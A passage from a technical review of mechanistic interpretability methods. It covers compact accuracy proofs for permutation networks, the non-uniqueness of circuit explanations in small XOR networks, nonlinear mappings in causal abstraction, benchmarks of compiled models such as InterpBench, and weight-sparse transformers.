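A weak guarantee may also come from a clumsy proof. When Gross and colleagues left out one technical step from the proof that needed the least computation, the guaranteed accuracy fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, while the computation needed stayed about the same. The guarantee covers only the network's outputs, so running every input always gives the best guarantee, even though it requires no understanding of the network. The evidence for the explanation is therefore how much computation it saves.

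*Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs for causal-mechanistic explanations produced by any method. A compact proof covers the network's accuracy over all its inputs, whereas the circuit proofs of Hadad and colleagues hold only for inputs close to a few chosen images.

### What the proofs found in the permutation networks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied this test to the dispute about permutations. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five items and tried to use the coset account to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. The best bound they could prove was 0% for every network.

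The account had left too much unspecified. It requires a neuron's two inputs to cancel when item 1 reaches place 5, but many choices of numbers would achieve this, and some would also bring the sum close to zero in other cases, causing the network to make mistakes. The account also doesn't determine the output weights precisely or mention the bias term. The program had to assume the worst case for all of these.

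Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. So the interventions' success was weaker support for the account than it had seemed, although their failure could have refuted it.

The new account combines the two earlier ones. The matrices of the standard representation act on four-dimensional vectors, and every permutation shuffles one set of five evenly spaced vectors among themselves. Each neuron's weights come from a pair of these vectors, so one complete circuit has 5 × 5 = 25 kinds of neuron. Because the matrices move the vectors, the weights match entries of the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Many permutations leave a given vector where it is, so the weights take the same value for all the permutations in a coset, as Stander and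 colleagues observed. Both earlier papers described individual neurons correctly but did not fully explain how the neurons work together.

The combined account also explains why networks learned the standard representation more often than another with matrices of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues could not explain. The smallest suitable set for the other representation has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 kinds of neuron, compared with 25 for the standard representation. Across all the representations, networks learned those with smaller sets more often.

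To calculate a guarantee, the program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. In this network, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so checking one pair of permutations is enough to show whether the network is right for all of them. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. Suppose the right answer for a pair leads by 5 points in the idealised network. If the gap between real and ideal scores can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right, but if it could reduce the lead by 6, the program can't count that pair as correct.

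| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Combined account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the account. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and in others a quantity that should have been the same for every neuron varied. Among the 55 networks without either fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers reported, so checking for those properties would not have revealed that some networks worked differently.

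The threefold saving in time is small compared with the four-million-fold saving for finding the largest of four numbers, partly because two permutations of five items give only 14,400 possible inputs. The saving would increase for larger groups because, with a fixed number of neurons, the time to run every input grows with the cube of the group's size, while the time for the new proof grows with its square.

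Wu and colleagues treat the 0% guarantee for the coset account as only weak evidence against it, since someone might find a better way to turn the same explanation into a proof. A high guarantee would be strong evidence for an explanation. Their argument against the coset account is stronger than the 0% alone, because they also identified the details it left open and supplied them. They do not claim the same understanding of the roughly half of the networks that their own account does not cover.

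### Hidden rules and very small models

Stephen Casper reversed the problem in a 2023 challenge. He trained an image network and a transformer on labels produced by functions he kept secret, and asked researchers to recover the functions by studying the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn submitted solutions for both networks.

Recovering a labelling function is a real test of interpretability methods, because Casper knew the right answer and the solvers didn't. But he knew only the function, not how the network computed it. If the hidden function had been addition modulo 59, "it adds modulo 59" would have been a correct solution for both a Clock network and a Pizza network, even if the solver had mistaken one for the other. A solver could also state the function exactly and still be unable to predict the network's mistakes, if the network had learned the function imperfectly.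 To check an account of the network's steps, Casper would have needed the kinds of evidence that distinguished the Clock from the Pizza.

The networks in these studies were also unusually well suited to reverse-engineering. Stander and colleagues note that they could run every input, that the models were small, and that mathematicians had already studied the task in depth and developed tools for describing functions on groups. The team still found the work difficult and the circuits surprising.

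Without such a well-developed theory, even much smaller networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The researchers released them as test cases for the ambitious side of the debate over full reverse engineering. They think that side has put too little effort into completely understanding slightly complex models. They also think that fully understanding a model with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can do the same for a large language model.

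*AlgZoo* acknowledges the earlier work on modular addition and groups but judges that the field is not close to fully understanding the *AlgZoo* models, at least by its demanding standard. Their size can't be the main reason. The modular-addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues has more than 200,000 parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest *AlgZoo* model. But once they noticed its periodic patterns, they could describe most of what it does with five frequencies.

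## Whether there is only one right explanation

A proof made it possible to compare the two accounts of combining permutations by exposing details that one of them had left open. Other disputes may not end this way, because conflicting explanations of a single network can all pass the tests researchers use. In statistics, a model's parameters are identifiable if the data allow only one set of values. Méloux and colleagues use identifiability in interpretability to mean that only one explanation meets the criteria for a good one.

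Explanations can differ without conflicting, for example if one covers attention heads and another covers single neurons. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour in the same way but either name different procedures or place the same procedure in different parts of the network.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a large model, so Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

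They searched for explanations in two ways. The first search started from the network. They ran every possible circuit on its own, kept those that always gave the right answer, and then looked for every consistent way to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates. The second search started from procedures. They took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values, accepting only an IIA of 100%.

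| Question | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| How many circuits reproduce the output perfectly? | 85 |
| How many readings does each circuit have? | 535.8 on average, 45,543 in total |
| How many of the two formulas fit the network perfectly? | Both |
| In how many places do they fit? | 159 in total |

Whether the search started from circuits or from formulas, it found more than one possible procedure and more than one possible location. In another XOR network of the same size, the researchers found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. This time they tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted perfectly.

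### Why one circuit has many readings

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from the second network, which shows where the ambiguity comes from. The circuit has two neurons in its second hidden layer, here called R and S. To read R as a logic gate, someone has to choose a threshold above which its activation counts as 1.

| Inputs | Activation of R | R with threshold 0.151 | R with threshold 0.397 |
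|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | below 0.151 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | between 0.151 and 0.397 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | above 0.397 | 1 | 1 |

R means "the inputs are equal" with the lower threshold and "both inputs are 1" with the higher one. In one of the 24 readings, R has the first meaning and the output neuron reverses it, ignoring S. In another, S means "the inputs differ" and the output neuron copies it, ignoring R. These two readings differ on which neuron carries the answer.

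Both readings are consistent because consistency concerns only the values that occur together when the network runs normally. An interchange intervention would rule out at least one of them. Suppose researchers copy the value of R from a run on 1 and 1 into a run on 0 and 1. If the output neuron reverses R, the answer should change from 1 to 0, but if it copies S, the answer should stay at 1. So the number of readings is enormous partly because the consistency test is lenient.

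The formulas passed the stricter test, but the four that fitted the second network are less different than they seem. Two of them, "A or B, but not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in whether 1 or 0 stands for "true" in each neuron. The other two add a redundant step. The disagreement about location is harder to dismiss, because assigning "A or B" to either of two neurons gives a perfect score.

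### Network size and training

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where a formula fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect fit for a formula, and none had exactly one reading. The search undercounted readings because it skipped circuits that contained most of the network.

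Training made some difference:

- Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations per function, on average, as the number of functions rose to four. Beyond that, there was no clear change.
- Training to a much lower loss modestly reduced the number of formulas that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted.
- Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.
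- Showing some inputs more often than others led to more circuits and more readings, without affecting the fit of the formulas.

Even untrained networks that happened to compute a Boolean function had several explanations.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could list circuits only in its last few layers, which have ten neurons in total, and found 3,209 that worked. Each of these could be combined with any working circuit in the earlier layers, so the full network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

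### From a passed test to a mechanism

These results support an argument against treating a perfect score as proof of a mechanism:

1. A mechanistic explanation names a particular procedure and the parts of the network that run it.
2. A test checks only some consequences of that explanation, such as the outputs after certain swaps.
3. Conflicting explanations can have the same consequences in every case tested.
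4. At most one of the conflicting explanations describes the network's actual mechanism.
5. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that an explanation describes the actual mechanism.

The exhaustive searches show that, for the small networks, conflicting explanations can pass the same tests. The claim that at most one of them is right is more doubtful. If two neurons hold the same value, an explanation that mentions only one of them is incomplete rather than false. Two formulas that differ only in what counts as "true" can also both be right.

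Despite this argument, the tests are still useful. In the second XOR network, all 56 formulas predict the network's outputs correctly, but the tests ruled out 52 of them, leaving four.

Applying the conclusion to language models assumes that the problem persists at that scale. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it might not, but say that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. They found that wider networks had more explanations, while networks that learned more tasks had fewer for each task. Language models are very wide and learn a great many tasks, so the two findings suggest opposite answers for them.

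### Asking for less, or for more

One reply is that an explanation only needs to predict what a model will do and help people control it. In a 2023 debate about distributed alignment search, Makelov and colleagues warned that replacing activations along a direction can switch on a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use. The output then changes as predicted, although the explanation misrepresents how the model works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues answered that people could still use such an explanation to predict and control the model's behaviour. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but not for someone who wants to know what it will do when the pathway stays dormant.

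Others would make the criteria for an explanation stricter. The simplest extra rule is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this did not leave only one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's activations and to give causal grounds for leaving any component out. This requirement would count against a circuit that includes only one of two redundant neurons.

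A third approach, which Vilas and colleagues took from cognitive neuroscience, is to combine several kinds of test. This can help, as in the XOR circuit, where an interchange intervention distinguishes between explanations that consistency alone does not. But more than one explanation may still pass every test.

One can also accept more than one explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Descriptions at different levels of detail can also all be correct, such as an account of heads and an account of the neurons inside them. This reasoning does not cover the two readings that differ on whether R or S carries the answer, because they describe the same neurons at the same level.

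### Mappings that can fit anything

Every test of this kind also depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into the variables of a procedure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the translation, researchers can match any procedure for a task perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof's two most important conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.

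The earlier network that adds a, b and c shows roughly how such a match comes about. Suppose someone wrongly claims that it computes b + c first. If a layer's activations differ for every input, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from them and output b + c = 5. To swap in the value 14 from the input (4, 5, 9), the mapping selects any activations that make the later layers output 1 + 14 = 15. The false hypothesis passes, but only because the mapping does the addition.

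Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such mappings in practice. They used small invertible neural networks as nonlinear mappings and compared them with linear ones. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. For this task, nonlinear mappings reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights. For IOI, they tested a procedure that checks the order of the names, and reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task.

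In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most complex mapping scored nearly 100% throughout training, even though the model began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 steps. The linear mapping's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This makes linear mappings look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. However, a procedure that begins by copying the first object stayed at around 50% with all the mappings, which they attribute to the nonlinear mappings still being too small.

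The result resembles an old problem in philosophy. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, the claim that a system carries out a computation becomes trivial. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that a network implements a procedure in a minimal sense whenever some mapping exists. They deny that this makes the procedure a good explanation, which should also predict what the network will do with new inputs.

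Their example is a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was too general. Sutter and colleagues found this kind of failure in their own mappings, which had low IIA when the IOI test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

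Testing mappings on new kinds of input is a good way to catch those that do the computation themselves, but it can't help with XOR, because the test already includes all four possible inputs. Researchers can also allow only linear mappings, as most do. In a trained network for the task with two pairs, rotating the activations was enough to reveal the expected procedure, but looking at groups of individual neurons was not. However, some small recurrent networks store sequences in a nonlinear way, which a linear mapping would miss. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained language model in which a causal variable has a nonlinear encoding, so linear mappings remain a reasonable starting point. Using them still assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers should state that assumption when their explanation relies on it.

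### Claims that two models share a circuit

Uncertainty about one network's circuit also makes comparisons between networks uncertain. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple logical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For example, given proofs of p and q, the model had to name the step that proves "p and q". The proof rules were fixed, while names and irrelevant premises varied at random.

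Researchers compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights had to be zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuits. On problems that both models solved, the overlap between the two lists (shared heads divided by all heads on either list) was 0.67, which looks like good evidence of a shared circuit.

However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so both lists tended to fill up with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, with the circuits and scores unchanged. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.16, about the same as their random baseline.

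Some of Sheng and Fu's findings were more stable. They ranked models that had started reinforcement learning from different earlier versions by circuit size, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented queries and keys differently. They also ablated components that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof step but not to the circuits for its simpler parts. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined steps fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler steps stayed at 99.5% or more. These components clearly matter for combining steps, even if another method would select a somewhat different set. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties, and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

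Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a broader demand based on identification assumptions, a term from economics for the conditions under which evidence supports one particular causal claim. For instance, when researchers replace an activation and the output changes, they usually assume that they haven't switched on a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether their claim is causal, explain what identifies the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

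None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They also report finding no such section in 30 more papers, but the two people who assessed those saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and could easily have missed one in the main text. The audit is weak evidence of how common the omission is, but the proposal doesn't depend on the audit, because readers can't judge a claim that rests on unstated conditions.

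Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid choosing a single explanation by testing whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either works. Two interpretations count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, the method makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score of 1 means the comparison cannot distinguish the two networks, and 0 means it always can.

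Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks with known mechanisms. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They trained 100 variants of each, using the technique behind InterpBench. Variants of the same program had high scores when compared with each other. Comparisons between different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and comparisons between sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01.

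For IOI, pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families had average scores of 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 for pairs across the two families. This agrees with published circuits, which also differ between the families. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But making variants of a language model requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so a mistake in identifying the circuit could distort the score. The method also compares activations through linear mappings, so it relies on the same assumption about how networks store information.

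### Several descriptions of a designed mechanism

A compiled model has a known mechanism, but more than one description of it may still pass the check. Geiger and colleagues describe two logic circuits that could serve as a test case. Both circuits take two pairs of inputs, each input 0 or 1, and output 1 if the inputs match in both pairs or in neither.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
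| Design X | Does the first pair match? | Does the second pair match? | 1 if parts 1 and 2 are equal |
| Design Y | Does the first pair match? | The final answer, computed from all four inputs | A copy of part 2 |

Suppose someone builds design Y, and a researcher claims that it is design X. The researcher tests the claim with the base input 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match, and the source input 1, 0, 0, 0, where only the second pair matches. If the claim is right, replacing part 1 with its value from the source should change the answer from 1 to 0. Design Y's output does not depend on part 1, so the answer stays at 1 and the claim is refuted.

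The researcher can make design X pass by choosing another mapping. Neither part of design Y stores whether the second pair matches, but the researcher can work it out, because the second pair matches exactly when parts 1 and 2 are equal. In the base run both parts are 1, so the second pair matches. The researcher changes "the first pair matches" to 0, keeps "the second pair matches" at 1, and translates back, which sets both parts to 0. The answer becomes 0, as design X predicts. The same translation works for every pair of inputs, so design X passes every interchange intervention on a circuit that somebody built as design Y.

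Design Y is still the better candidate for the mechanism, because the builder specified it and it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes either part alone. Design X predicts this incorrectly, and its interventions work only because the mapping rewrites part 2 whenever the value for the first pair changes. The mapping is also nonlinear, so a researcher who allowed only linear mappings would reject it. Geiger and colleagues accept that design Y implements design X in the minimal sense, but agree that many people would feel it doesn't, which they attribute to a sense of what makes a good explanation.

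Other alternatives can't be rejected in this way, and there may be no reason to reject them. A description that swaps the meanings of 0 and 1 in one part, and adjusts the next step to match, makes all the same predictions as the builder's specification. A less detailed description also makes the same predictions about the variables it keeps. The specification is guaranteed to be correct, but other descriptions can be correct too. A benchmark that marks an explanation as wrong should therefore state which mappings it allows and include an intervention for which the explanation and the specification predict different results.

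## What success on a designed mechanism says about a learned one

Suppose a circuit-finding method does well on InterpBench, and researchers then run it on GPT-2 small, where it returns 20 attention heads. They can't check these heads against a known design, because GPT-2 small doesn't have one. The method's success on InterpBench is a reason to believe the result only to the extent that learned mechanisms resemble designed ones.

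### Two inferences

One inference goes from success on designed mechanisms to trust in the method:

1. The method recovers the designed mechanisms in a set of test networks.
2. Learned mechanisms are like the designed ones in every respect that affects whether the method works.
3. The method's findings about learned mechanisms are therefore probably right.

A negative inference goes from failure to distrust:

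1. The method fails to recover designed mechanisms.
2. Designed mechanisms are easier for the method than the learned mechanisms of large models.
3. The method will therefore fail on large models too.

In both cases researchers can measure whether the first premise is true, but the second is an assumption about networks that nobody fully understands.

Lindner and colleagues argue that a method's success on compiled models doesn't show that it will work on learned ones. They recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", because these models will always be simpler and easier to interpret than real ones. For example, Tracr aligns each variable with particular dimensions of the residual stream, so researchers can often read a variable directly from the activations. A method could do well just by exploiting this alignment.

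Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench's small models, it won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. They call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" in this sense, but the term is confusing because the argument assumes that small models are the best case for the method.

Failing an easy test can be more informative than passing it. As a made-up example, suppose half of all methods are reliable on large models.

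| Test | Reliable methods that pass | Unreliable methods that pass | Chance that a method is reliable if it passes | Chance if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and fair | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Distorted by a quirk of the test networks | 50% | 40% | 56% | 45% |

Passing the fair test raises the chance that a method is reliable only from 50% to 60%, while failing it lowers the chance to 20%. Failing the distorted test hardly changes that chance, because many reliable methods also fail it.

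### Failures that may not carry over

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in InterpBench's models, which may distort the benchmark in this way for methods that use gradients. The gradients may be small because training a model until it passes every intervention makes it extremely confident. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 90%, the loss changes at a rate of 0.1 with respect to the difference between the two logits. At 99.99%, the rate is 0.0001, a thousand times smaller.

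Small gradients would hurt subnetwork probing because its penalty for keeping components could then remove ones the model needs, although Gupta and colleagues tried many penalties, which should partly correct for this. EAP only ranks edges, so shrinking all gradients equally would not affect it. Its poor results are easier to explain if the gradient vanishes on some important edges but not on others. EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points, did well on the same models, which is consistent with this explanation.

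The *MIB* results also count against assuming that EAP's failure on InterpBench carries over to large models. In GPT-2 small, EAP with values from another input produced circuits about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, though it did worse in Qwen-2.5. Faithful circuits can still be wrong, so this doesn't prove that EAP works on GPT-2 small, but it scored better there than its InterpBench results suggested.

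Lindner and colleagues mention another exception, where a method depends on something that real models have and compiled ones lack. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an obvious candidate, since they are designed to find many rarely active features. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on InterpBench because its models have too few features for the results to mean much.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a failure that is more likely to carry over to learned mechanisms. A cross-layer transcoder replaces a model's MLP layers with rarely active features that can each write to several later layers, and researchers use it to trace circuits in language models. In a small model that computes Boolean functions by a known mechanism, transcoders could turn a circuit with many steps into a sum of one-step circuits. For instance, a network might first compute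 "x and y" and then combine the result with z. A transcoder could instead use one feature that detects all three inputs and writes straight to the last layer, which would give the right output but leave the intermediate step out of the explanation.

The paper traces this failure to the transcoder's training objective, which is the same when researchers use the method on a language model. A failure on a designed mechanism is a much stronger warning about large models if it comes from the method rather than from how someone built the test network.

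### Differences that can break a method

The positive inference fails if learned mechanisms differ from designed ones in a way that matters to the method. There are at least five such differences:

- Language models probably store features in superposition, while Tracr keeps variables apart. In the earlier case of five features in two dimensions, raising the reading of feature 1 by 1 also raises two other readings by 0.31 and lowers the remaining two by 0.81. An interchange intervention on one feature would disturb all five, so a correct hypothesis could fail the test.
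- Each InterpBench model has one circuit, but a language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same weights. A head that copies names in one task may do something else in another. A method that looks at only one task can mistake a small part of the head's work for its whole function.
- Compiled weights contain only what the program needs, and strict training penalises backups. In GPT-2 small, other heads take over when researchers ablate the heads that copy the name. A method that ablates one component at a time can underestimate both.
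- A step in a RASP program has an exact result. Circuits in language models often just make some tokens more or less likely, which RASP cannot express, as Lindner and colleagues point out. If 100 components each supply 1% of an effect, a method that discards everything below 2% will find nothing.
- A design comes with a list of variables, such as `is_x`, and a language model does not. Distributed alignment search can only look for a variable that someone has proposed. Its success on designed networks is no help if nobody thinks of the variable that a language model actually uses.

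Results differ between networks with designed mechanisms and networks with learned ones. With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked edited circuits almost twice as often for published circuits as for InterpBench circuits. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions of InterpBench circuits but got most of the Llama-3-8B circuit wrong.

Researchers can test the similarity premise one difference at a time. For example, they could add backup heads to a designed network and see whether a method still finds the circuit. If the method fails, its results on GPT-2 small deserve less trust. Success would make redundancy a weaker reason to doubt those results, although the method might still fail when redundancy and superposition occur together.

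### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues tried to add superposition to compiled models. They used a matrix W to squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and trained only W, leaving all the other weights as Tracr had set them. The loss had two parts:

L(W) = output error + Σ ‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖²

The sum runs over the layers, where h(x) is a layer's output in the compiled model and ĥ(x) is its output in the compressed one. The second part rewards the compressed model for keeping the original intermediate values.

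The `frac_prevs` model needed only six of its 14 dimensions to do the task as well as before. When it was compressed to eight dimensions, `is_x` and the output mostly kept their own dimensions. The compressed model discarded the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need to tell apart, and stored the positions in overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had found something similar in toy networks, but this model is a transformer that carries out several steps.

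Compression left the sorting model's accuracy nearly perfect but did not preserve its layer outputs. Their average cosine similarity to the original outputs stayed at about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled model has a separate dimension for every possible place, but the compressed model seems to store the place as a single number.

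The compressed model may still sort by counting how many numbers are smaller. But the design no longer describes how it stores the count, so a researcher who correctly reported the new encoding would seem wrong. The encoding changed even though training could alter only one matrix and the loss penalized departures from the original model, restrictions that ordinary training doesn't have. Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also see it as a chance to learn which encodings networks tend to use.

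### How realistic InterpBench is

Strict training was intended to make networks more realistic while preserving their designed mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues tested this by comparing strictly trained models with Tracr models and with "natural" models, which they trained on the same tasks using only the correct outputs.

First, they compared the weight distributions of models for `frac_prevs` using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Then they ran ACDC at many thresholds, mean-ablated every component it excluded, and recorded the remaining accuracy. If two models respond alike, their accuracies should rise and fall together as the threshold changes. The table gives the correlation between these accuracies, averaged over five tasks.

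| Model compared with the natural one | Difference in weights (lower is more similar) | Correlation of accuracy after ablation (higher is more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Strict training | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary interchange intervention training (IIT) | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Strictly trained models are clearly closer to natural ones than Tracr models are. However, neither test compares mechanisms. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy whatever it computes but leave the distribution of the weights unchanged. In models from ordinary IIT, components outside the designed circuit affect the output, yet these models did slightly better than the strictly trained ones. Gupta and colleagues consider this gap too small to support any strong claim.

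The "natural" models are tiny transformers trained on one algorithmic task, so they lack most of the features that make language models hard to explain. The tests support generalizing from InterpBench to other small models trained on similar tasks, but they provide little support for generalizing to GPT-2 small.

For almost every task, ACDC identified components at least as well in the Tracr models as in InterpBench's strictly trained ones, and it identified edges at least as well for all but five tasks. Part of a method's success on compiled models may therefore disappear when gradient descent sets the weights, even if the designed circuit is the same.

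### Several circuits in one network

Gupta and colleagues suggest making each benchmark model carry out many circuits. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had already worked on polysemantic transformers with known circuits in 2024. Gupta and colleagues adopted Anders and Garriga-Alonso's changes to strict training for InterpBench's later models.

Researchers could use a model with several circuits to test whether a method confuses two tasks that share a head. But strict training penalises every component that affects the answer and isn't assigned to the task, so the designer has to specify each task's components in advance, including which heads the tasks share. In a language model, this sharing develops during training, perhaps in ways no designer would think of. Letting it develop that way in the designed model would make the model more realistic, but its mechanism would no longer be fully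 known, as with the compressed sorting model.

Artificial activations avoid this problem by leaving out the network. The test in which most types of SAE recovered fewer than a tenth of 3,200 known directions had realistic numbers of overlapping features, but no steps connecting them. It can show that a method finds the wrong features, but not whether a method can work out what a network does with them.

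### Training models that are easier to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in a way that should make the learned mechanisms simpler, rather than designing any mechanism themselves. Gao cited these models as progress towards full reverse engineering.

After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. When neurons have few connections, it is hard for the model to spread a concept over many dimensions, which should discourage superposition.

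They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they mean-ablated as many neurons and individual channels as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

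The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between these components and the rest of the network. The other 32 may serve other purposes.

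For a different task, the explanation predicted mistakes. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
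| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one | one |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one | two |
| Comment with a stray bracket, then a flat list | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two | one |

The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the real model. These mistakes are better evidence for the explanation than a good score on ordinary lists, because few people would have expected them without the explanation. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may average brackets too, but they could fail for other reasons.

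### From sparse models to dense ones

Gao and colleagues concede that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability and are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. An explanation of a sparse model is therefore mainly useful if it also helps us understand dense models.

To connect sparse models to an existing dense model, researchers trained the sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and the dense one at every layer. Part of the training rewarded a mixture of both models for predicting the same tokens as the dense model alone. The researchers then gave the models a string that began with a double quotation mark and, in the sparse model, changed the channel for the type of mark to "single". When they translated this change into the dense model, that model became much more likely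 to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

These experiments show that the bridge can find information about quotation marks in the dense model and that changing this information affects the output. They don't show that the dense model processes the information in the same steps as the sparse one. Sheng and Fu found that the circuits of a dense model and a sparse one shared few groups of connections, in some comparisons hardly more than expected by chance. They trained the two models separately, without bridges, so their result doesn't refute the method, but it is a reason not to assume that sparse and dense models have the same circuits.

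*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, which is not true of dense models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes the goal as understanding each weight on all the training data, because a component can have different functions on different inputs. Explanations of individual weights could cover the 32 connections that the circuit for closing strings leaves out.

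### Simple circuits that misdescribe the model

A small, readable circuit can still misrepresent the model it comes from. Drori (*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, 2026) trained sparse models on simple stories, mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller, and then compared the circuits with the full models.

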